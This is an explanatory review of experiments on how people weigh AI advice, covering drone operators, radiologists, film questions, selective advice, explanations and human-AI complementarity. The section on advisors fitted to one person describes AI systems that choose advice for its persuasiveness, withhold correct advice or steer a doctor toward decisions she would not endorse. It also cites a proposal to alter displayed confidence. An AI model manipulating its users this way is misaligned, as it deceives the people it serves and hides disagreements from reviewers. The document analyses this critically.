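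The robot described itself as fallible, but the participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of disagreements and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, and after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen did not affect how often they switched.

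UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reported that "about two-thirds of people" let a robot change their minds. The paper's percentages are shares of disagreements, so they don't show how many people changed their minds at least once.

The published figures imply that the drone operators accepted about 72% of the robot's correct disagreements (hits) and 53% of its wrong ones (false alarms). These rates give a discrimination of d′ ≈ 0.50 and a response bias of c ≈ −0.33, compared with d′ ≈ 0.43 and c ≈ 0.63 from the average rates that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. The drone operators were therefore about as good as the people in those datasets at recognising correct advice, but much readier to accept advice of any quality. Since the robot was right in only 28% of the disagreements, they would have done best to reject its advice every time it disagreed with them.

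But they had no way of knowing that, and anyone who thought the robot was more accurate than they were had good reason to switch. Participants rated the robot as highly intelligent, and those who gave the highest ratings switched most. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence of its accuracy, that an impressive robot was competent. Even so, people who switched were no more confident in the robot's answer than they had been in their own.

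### Automation bias among professionals

Researchers usually use *automation bias* to mean following a machine's advice without checking it properly, and so adopting its errors. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean giving the machine's evidence more weight than one's own. They found that the radiologists they studied instead gave more weight to their own evidence.

Wrong advice can nonetheless badly impair professionals' judgment. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The Radiological Society of North America reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy was 85% or 93% when the AI's advice was correct, depending on how the AI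 explained it, but only 26% or 24% when the advice was wrong.

These drops do not prove that the doctors relied on AI too much, because even someone who gives an accurate aid its proper weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To judge that, we also need to know how often the AI errs in ordinary use. If the physicians in RSNA's report kept the same rates with an aid that was right 80% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 73% or 79%. They would do slightly worse than the aid alone, mostly because they would still err in many cases where it was right.

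A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still repeat many of its mistakes. The eye movements in the mammography experiment are more worrying than the fall in accuracy, because they suggest that an all-clear from the AI led readers to gather less evidence themselves.

The limited evidence from military and security settings suggests that people there tend to distrust machine advice. Logg and colleagues found that American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may not notice automation bias in themselves, so their written comments can't rule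 it out. They might also accept a machine's identification of what is in an aerial photograph but reject its advice on whether an attack is justified.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people had to give an answer or a probability. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model they used would almost always be wrong.

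In three of the experiments, some participants played for money. They gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the percentage of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| Prepared wrong answers on request | 44 | 3 | – | – |
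| Stakes explained once | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Reminder of stakes before each question | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically. Money had a small effect by comparison. Explaining the stakes once did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. Reminding them before every question did, but people with AI still declined far less often than those without it. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that stakes would make less difference when AI was available.

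Financial stakes changed how people used the AI. When people had to request advice, they asked for it on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions with money at stake, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without. Their accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% without stakes to 14–17% with them. In the experiments where people could request advice, accuracy without AI was 27–33%.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their confidence measurements allow a simpler explanation, which is that people with AI were too sure of their answers and may not have lowered their threshold at all. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI, or 38 when there were stakes, and about 75 with AI in both cases. When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half. It therefore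 made sense for people who really were 75% sure to answer.

Making people more willing to answer is not always a bad effect of AI. The model's answers were deliberately wrong, but when the researchers checked newer models, those models were often right on all but the hardest question. Much of the same behavior would have been sensible with a reliable model.

### Why the same person can be stubborn and easily swayed

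The drone operators who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. Such confidence can produce both errors, even if a person always discounts the machine by the same amount. The table shows how accurate an aid must be before someone switches to its answer, assuming the two possible answers are equally likely and errors are independent.

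| How sure she is of her own answer | Perfect use of the aid | Radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

Someone who weighs a machine's advice against her own judgment as the radiologists did will overrule almost any machine if she is 80% sure, but if she is 55% sure, she will defer to one she believes is right two times in three. The drone operators' average initial confidence was 55, so they might have discounted the robot as heavily as the radiologists discounted their AI and still have switched most of the time. However, they rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so the 55 isn't a probability.

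Confidence therefore helps only if people are more confident when they are right. The operators had some sense of when they were right, since they switched more often when their first answer had been wrong. In the radiology experiment, 48% of participants improved with AI. According to later research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

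Expertise probably affects how people respond to machine advice partly by making them more confident. Inside Precision Medicine describes an experiment in Cologne in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, but less than they misled novices. Experts have more evidence of their own to weigh against a wrong suggestion. But the same confidence makes them more likely to reject a correct one, so resisting bad advice doesn't by itself show that they use machines better.

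There is less evidence about time pressure. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the usual time pressures on clinicians to make automation bias worse. That is plausible, because checking advice takes time, but it is only a prediction. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated the pattern. The drone operators had unlimited time to answer but too little time to see the images, so their evidence was weak and further thought could not improve it.

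The drone operators switched in most disagreements, even though each time they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Committing first also does not seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI so little weight, because the pattern of results was similar for those who saw its predictions only after a first reading and those who saw them from the start. In the film experiments, by contrast, people with no answer of their own could replace "I don't know" with the AI's answer without having to abandon anything.

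### Incentives and laboratory tasks

Low stakes don't explain the results of these experiments well. In the radiology experiment, some participants could win a $120 bonus that depended on the accuracy of their probabilities, and it made no significant difference. The radiologists also did about as well as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital. However, a bonus can't reproduce the fear of harming a patient or being sued, and the radiologists knew that these patients had been treated long ago.

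The drone operators couldn't harm anyone either. They reported taking the task seriously, and they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse, which suggests they weren't switching carelessly. The objection applies most to the film experiments, because a participant could win or lose at most 60 cents. Even that amount made people ask the AI for advice less often, and larger stakes might have a larger effect.

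The choice of task limits the results more than the money does. The robot's opinion was random, and the film questions were meant to make the model fail. These designs show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would get it at work, so the drop in accuracy can't be used to estimate the harm AI advice does in practice. The radiology experiment used realistic cases and a useful AI, so it is better evidence about the net effect of an aid. But it tested only one classifier, which reported probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether radiologists would treat generative AI the same way.

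The drone operators also never learned whether their answers had been right. With feedback, they could have noticed within a few dozen trials that the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. People who work with the same aid for months may get that chance if they find out how their cases ended.

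## What changes the weight: experience, timing, explanations and stated confidence

A person who learns the outcomes of her cases can find out which of a machine's answers to doubt, which would improve her discrimination (d′). Many changes to an aid shift only her response bias (c), or how readily she accepts its advice. Accepting advice more readily helps when she gives too little weight to a machine that is more accurate than she is, but it is harmful when the machine is less accurate.

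### Feedback and model updates

In the game with Marvin, Bansal and colleagues generated the true answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves. This isolates the effect of feedback. Players learned where Marvin went wrong more easily when his errors depended on few features and always followed the pattern.

Real machines' errors seldom follow such a neat pattern, and an update can change the pattern. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

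Marvin's payoffs show how expensive this can be. A player who knows to compute the blue squares averages 3.2 cents per box. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but all the remaining errors fall on boxes she trusts. In a hundred boxes she still accepts 80, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong, so she averages

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box.

She now accepts every wrong verdict and rejects only correct ones. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents a box, 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each box she plays under the old belief costs her 3 cents, which takes 15 boxes under the new belief to recover.

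Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They retrained models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, and the average scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The updates were drastic, increasing the training data from 200 cases to 5,000, so an ordinary update may score higher. Developers can penalise a new model during training for errors on cases the old one got right. In these tests, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it substantially.

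### Loss of unaided skill

Working with a machine can also change how people judge cases without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own, and their first estimates came to resemble the algorithm's. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people in this group almost never did either. People who received no advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average.

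Their first estimates did not become less accurate overall, so they had not lost skill in general, but they gave up a judgment that the algorithm could not supply. This increased the overlap between their evidence and the machine's, which leaves a person with less to add.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although the 19 doctors were experienced.

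Critics replied that a comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused the fall. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have just paid less attention when it was off, which would be as bad for the patients but easier to reverse than a lost skill.

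### Answering first and being made to think

People who answer before seeing the machine's answer have to gather some evidence of their own. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of defendants, people made their most accurate predictions when they answered first and could then revise. But answering first did not protect good answers very well. Noti and Chen reanalysed the data and found that the first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the algorithm's. The experiments with drone operators, radiologists and predictions of rearrest also don't suggest that answering first improves discrimination.

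*Cognitive forcing* makes advice harder to accept without thought, for instance by making people wait for it or ask for it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) say in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that it reduces over-reliance but requires more effort. In the film experiments, having to ask did little to deter people, who requested the AI's answer to most questions.

Reducing over-reliance doesn't always improve decisions. The woman in the running example accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which makes her right 75.4% of the time. Suppose forcing makes her more reluctant to accept advice (raising her c from 0.63 to 0.93) but leaves her discrimination unchanged. She then accepts only 13% of wrong advice, but also only 24% of correct advice, and her accuracy falls to 73.9%. Forcing suits people who accept too much advice, such as the drone operators, but it helps people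 who already reject too much only if it improves their ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen let software choose when to show advice. They trained a second model on 6,250 predictions from earlier participants to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the actual outcome than the person. In the new experiment, each participant judged 50 defendants, making a first prediction for each. One group then saw the algorithm's estimate only when the second model predicted it would help. Other groups saw it every time, never, or at random. A final group saw it exactly when it was closer to the actual outcome than the participant's first prediction, which no real system could do.

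The table gives each group's quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1). The last column shows how often people adopted the algorithm's exact estimate when it differed from their own.

| When people saw advice | Score | Adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random, in about a third of cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
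| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when it was closer | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice did significantly better than constant advice, but the absolute level is unimpressive. About 32.6% of the defendants in the data broke the terms of their release, so someone who predicted a 30% risk for every defendant would have scored

1 − (0.326 × 0.7² + 0.674 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.78.

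Noti and Chen also report that people with selective advice beat the algorithm on a linear score, which is 1 minus the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. That score encourages misreporting, because anyone who thinks a defendant's risk is below 50% does best by reporting zero. Reporting zero for every defendant would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment.

Much of the discrimination in this design comes from the software, because people can't accept wrong advice that they never see. The software chose correctly whether to show advice 74% of the time, compared with 42% if it had always shown it. People also adopted advice far more readily when it was rare. In the group shown advice at random, those who happened to get less of it followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. People in that group adopted advice more than twice as often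 as those who always saw it, but still scored lower. Rarity seems to shift response bias, and it makes good timing more important, because people readily follow rare advice even when it is shown at random.

### Explanations and advice split by type of data

An explanation is supposed to show whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, but it can do this only if the person can check it. A car buyer can check "the photographs show rust above the rear wheel" by looking at the photographs, but she can check "the price is reasonable for this mileage" only if she already knows what such cars cost. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that AI help improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

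In their own experiment, 240 people from Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 real listings with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The researchers had asked it for three verdicts on every car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both combined. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some participants also saw the other two verdicts, some saw short explanations, and some saw both the extra verdicts and the explanations. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

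The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates using the usual formulas. These participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the figures cover all the advice and can't be compared with d′ and c values calculated only from disagreements.

| What people saw besides the combined verdict | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
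| Nothing | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Mishra and colleagues call a decision "appropriate reliance" if the person accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. With only two possible answers, that is the same as being right. The two additions together raised the share of such decisions by about five points, mainly because people accepted more advice, both correct and wrong. Accepting all of it would have made them right 75% of the time. If the first group had kept its d′ of 0.31 but accepted 74% of the advice, like the last group, instead of 65%, it would have been right about 66% of the time. Greater readiness to accept advice therefore explains roughly four of the five points, and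 the rest could easily be chance.

Neither addition has been clearly shown to improve accuracy on its own. Across both comparisons, the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Explanations raised it by 2.9 points, which was significant only on the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.025).

When the two verdicts agreed, showing them separately raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Showing conflicting verdicts had no effect, even though the researchers had expected this to help most, because a conflict might warn people of an error.

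That resembles correlation neglect, but the participants had some excuse. In an ordinary system, agreement between the verdicts may well be a sign that the advice is correct. Agreement was uninformative here only because the researchers had chosen listings for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't have learned this during the experiment because they never found out which answers were right.

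### Stated confidence

A statement of confidence can improve discrimination because it differs from case to case. Suppose the aid in the running example is right on 95% of the questions in one half and 65% in the other, and reports which half each question belongs to. The person, who is right 70% of the time on both halves, can follow the aid on the first half and use her own answers on the second. She is then right 82.5% of the time, although the aid's overall accuracy is still 80%.

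The number is easy to misread when the two disagree. If the aid reports 65% and she would give the other answer, the chance that the aid is right is

(0.65 × 0.3) / (0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7) = 44%.

Her own answer is also evidence, and it lowers the probability that the aid is right. If she takes the 65% at face value, she will switch to the aid's answer when she should not, even though the aid has reported its confidence accurately.

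Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice when they saw how likely it was to be correct, or how uncertain the machine was. But showing people a number doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and gave them about a quarter of their proper weight. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, in which people saw the AI's confidence and a box around the light it had detected. They were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for people working alone and 79.0% for the AI. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the confidence scores clearly didn't help people much.

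### Teaching people when to rely on the machine

Mozannar and colleagues wanted to spare users from slowly discovering the AI's errors themselves. They first recorded how people did the task alone and how they used the AI without training. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. The software refined the descriptions by looking for cases outside a group that fitted its description and cases inside that did not. For example, one description changed from a highway at night in various weather to a "clear and uncongested highway" at night.

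In each lesson, the trainee worked on a case and then learned whether she and the AI had been right. Next she saw the rule, with other examples from the same group. Later she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

Each version of the experiment had about 50 participants, who judged 20 photographs under each condition. Training raised accuracy on the traffic lights from 77.2% to 82.6%, a statistically significant gain. Trained people also pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% without training. But people and the AI were almost equally accurate on this task, so using the AI more often at random would barely have raised accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues report no d′, but the gain probably came from better choices about when to use the AI, or from people getting better at the task itself.

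Practice may explain part of the benefit. People who received examples and feedback on cases chosen by another method, without the written rules, reached 80.4%, which was not far below 82.6% but also not significantly better than no training. Training also did not improve accuracy on a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, where accuracy was 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's advantage was too large for training to matter, since people alone were right only 52.8% of the time. Some of the AI's explanations also included a statement that it could not answer, which may already have warned people of errors.

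Showing the rules as live recommendations worked less well than teaching them. In the traffic-light task, trained people who also saw recommendations were right 79.9% of the time. In the question task, untrained people who saw recommendations were right 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points lower than people who did not see them, and took six seconds longer per question. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it gives no reason to add recommendations about whether to follow the machine's advice.

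### Advisors fitted to one person

Instead of teaching a person to use the machine, developers can fit the machine to her. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose advisors that take account of where a particular expert goes wrong, how readily she accepts advice, and how much trouble a disagreement causes her. For a case in which the advice contradicts her, the expected loss is

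p × (loss from the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss from her own answer) + α,

where p is the chance that she accepts it and α is the cost of dealing with the disagreement. If every error costs 1 and the advice has a probability q of being right, giving it saves on average

p × (2q − 1) − α.

An advisor built this way gives no advice when the result is negative. It also has to balance accuracy against persuasiveness. Before subtracting the penalty for disagreement, advice that is 90% likely to be right but accepted only 20% of the time saves her 0.16 errors, while advice that is 75% likely to be right and accepted half the time saves her 0.25.

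Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, an overconfident doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women. The fitted advisor gave 65% of its advice about women, although most patients were men. Its advice about women was also more accurate and more confident than a standard advisor's, and the simulated doctor accepted it nearly twice as often. Across the main simulations, standard advisors often left the expert worse off than she was alone once disagreements carried a penalty, while fitted advisors avoided such losses.

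In another simulation, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. The fitted advisor reduced the weighted total of the doctor's errors, but the number of errors rose by 17.6% because its advice led her to diagnose heart disease in more healthy patients. When its advice contradicted the doctor, its stated confidence averaged 87%, but it was right only 35% of the time. For the standard advisor, the figures were 96% and 34%. The fitted advisor's stated confidence correctly reported how often the underlying rule had been right across all the cases it covered, but that is a poor guide to how often it is right when a good doctor disagrees.

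Such advisors can sacrifice honesty to be more persuasive. Wolczynski and colleagues' software can't invent a confidence figure, but it selects advice partly because the figure will convince the doctor. She may take this for the software's best advice when it is the advice most likely to change her decision. If she disagrees with the developer about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, the advisor will steer her towards decisions she would not endorse.

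Mozannar and colleagues criticise a more direct form of this, a proposal to alter the confidence an AI displays so that people rely on it when they should. They argue that it "deliberately misleads the human". Noti and Chen guard against this by training the algorithm that estimates risk only for accuracy and using a second model that can show or withhold the estimate but never change it. But if the system withholds correct advice because a doctor would probably reject it, neither she nor anyone who later reviews the case learns that the advice differed from her judgment.

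The simulations also assume the doctor's habits stay the same. A doctor who discovers that the software chooses its advice to convince her has good reason to discount its stated confidence. If she does, the estimate of how readily she accepts advice will be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the advantage of a fitted advisor shrinks as that estimate gets worse. Only an experiment with people who know how the advisor works could show how much of the advantage would remain.

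## When a person with an AI aid is more accurate than the AI alone

An organisation that could let the machine decide alone needs to know whether a person using the machine would be more accurate. **Complementarity**, which some papers call *synergy*, means that the person and the machine together are more accurate than either alone. The woman in the running example doesn't achieve it, since she is right 75.4% of the time with the aid and the aid alone is right 80% of the time. She could reach 85% with the aid if she knew which questions she was good at.

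### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the question. It includes only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It covers 370 results from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the second result is a loss of 2.3 points. The gain over people alone may be too high, because there were signs that journals favour studies that show one. There were no such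 signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

The results varied widely, and two features of the experiments explained some of the variation. The table compares a person using an AI aid with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

| Experiments | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People created something open-ended, such as a text or image | 0.19 |
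| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Providing explanations, showing the AI's confidence, and recruiting a different kind of participant made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these factors and more to how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance.

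### Why it matters who is better alone

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review, so part of the gap between −0.54 and 0.46 comes from comparing the person and machine together with the better of the two alone. A person who ignores the machine performs as she would alone. She therefore scores zero if she is better than the machine, and falls short by the whole difference between them if the machine is better.

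That explains why people who are better than the machine seldom do badly on this measure, but not why they gained so much. Suppose the woman in the running example were right 80% of the time and her aid 70%. If she still accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, she would be right

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.34 = 80.0%

of the time, so the aid would gain her nothing. To gain from a less accurate machine, people must be fairly good at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice. Thomas Malone, one of the review's authors, proposes in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

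The review illustrates this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. (It is separate from Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews.)

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can estimate how well these participants judged the AI's advice if we assume that errors were independent and that everyone ended with either their own answer or the AI's. On the hotel reviews, someone who accepted a random 78% of the advice that contradicted them would also have been right 69% of the time, so that result doesn't require telling correct advice from wrong advice. On the birds, participants could reach 90% only by accepting at least 65% of the correct advice that contradicted them and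 rejecting at least 78% of the wrong advice. This accuracy implies a d′ of at least 2.1, about five times the figure for the woman in the running example.

The estimates fit Malone's explanation well, but the gain may depend on whether people can check the evidence themselves rather than on whether they are more accurate than the AI. Most people can look at a photograph again and check whether the bird has a red crown, but few know which signs indicate a fake review. Being able to check would improve both their own answers and their judgment of the AI's. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on different kinds of cases, which may partly explain how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

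### What later reviews found

The AI systems in this review are old, and few were generative. Its results had begun to change within the period it covers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that in the studies from 2022 and 2023, teams did no better or worse overall than the better of the person or the AI alone. One could therefore have expected teams with newer systems to outperform both, especially since the best results came from creative tasks, which suit generative AI.

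The average for generative AI doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers left out experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. The interval overlaps with the one in the earlier review, so there is no good evidence that complementarity has become rarer, but there is also no sign that it has become common.

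Most experiments on generative AI can't show whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone, because they never test the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include that comparison, and the 54 experiments they come from may differ from the rest. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), but *AutoAnalysis* tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats this result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

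Language models searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*, a review that updates itself as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company checked another 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These checks are encouraging but small. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers will usually be older than the ones its readers are using.

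The experiments may understate how well people can do with an AI aid. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original review and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten studies had conditions with feedback. When person and AI together were compared with the better of the two alone, the average effect size was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

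This fits what the game with Marvin showed about learning where a machine goes wrong. An explanation may help people only after they have learned which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers. But the figure of 0.30 is based on 24 results and could be due to chance. No study in the review randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

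Results from medical imaging are less discouraging than the averages, but the evidence is limited. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, reports that AI alone detected 89% of fractures and correctly cleared 92% of patients without one. Readers with AI achieved 88% and 93%, and readers without it 83% and 93%. Readers with AI were about as accurate as AI alone. However, only three studies tested readers with AI, and the other figures come from larger and different sets of studies.

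### Eight reliance patterns

An average can't show why a particular team fails to beat its machine, so Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examine what happens in each case. They consider yes/no decisions made as in a judge–advisor experiment, and call the eight possible combinations of right (1) and wrong (0) answers *reliance patterns*. The last column of the table shows how often each pattern occurred when radiologists diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans.

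| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final answer | Name in the paper | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
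| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |

Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means accepting correct advice after a wrong first answer, which isn't over-reliance in the usual sense.

Two conditions describe how a team settles its disagreements:

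- **Human Correction**: when the person keeps her own answer against the AI's, she is right more often than wrong, so Pr(101) > Pr(010).
- **Algorithmic Correction**: when she switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong, so Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Under a further condition, *Agreement*, the person never changes an answer that matches the AI's, so patterns 001 and 110 never occur. If Agreement holds, a team achieves complementarity exactly when it meets both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction (Theorem 1).

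The proof takes only a few lines. The team gains on the AI in every case where the AI is wrong and the final answer is right, and it loses in every case where the AI is right and the final answer is wrong. Therefore

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110).

Under Agreement, this reduces to Pr(101) − Pr(010), which is positive exactly when Human Correction holds. In the same way,

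team's accuracy − person's accuracy = Pr(011) + Pr(001) − Pr(100) − Pr(110),

which reduces to Pr(011) − Pr(100). If the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats her, so Human Correction is the only condition left to check.

In a hundred questions, the woman in the running example keeps her own answer against the aid's about 27 times. She is right in 11.2 of those cases and wrong in 15.8, so she does not meet Human Correction, and her accuracy is 4.6 points below the aid's 80%. She does meet Algorithmic Correction, because when she switches to the aid's answer, it is right in 8.2 cases and wrong in 2.8, which makes her 5.4 points more accurate than she is alone.

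The theorem only rearranges the definition of accuracy, so it holds whether or not errors are independent and assumes nothing about how people think. It can't predict which teams will achieve complementarity, but it shows which of a person's decisions to examine when a team falls short.

### The knee scans and the "dominance trap"

Twelve radiologists read the knee scans with help from a simulated AI. The table lists 1,548 decisions, although 12 radiologists and 120 scans would give 1,440. The radiologists were right 76% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 77% after, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so Human Correction failed. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times, so Algorithmic Correction held.

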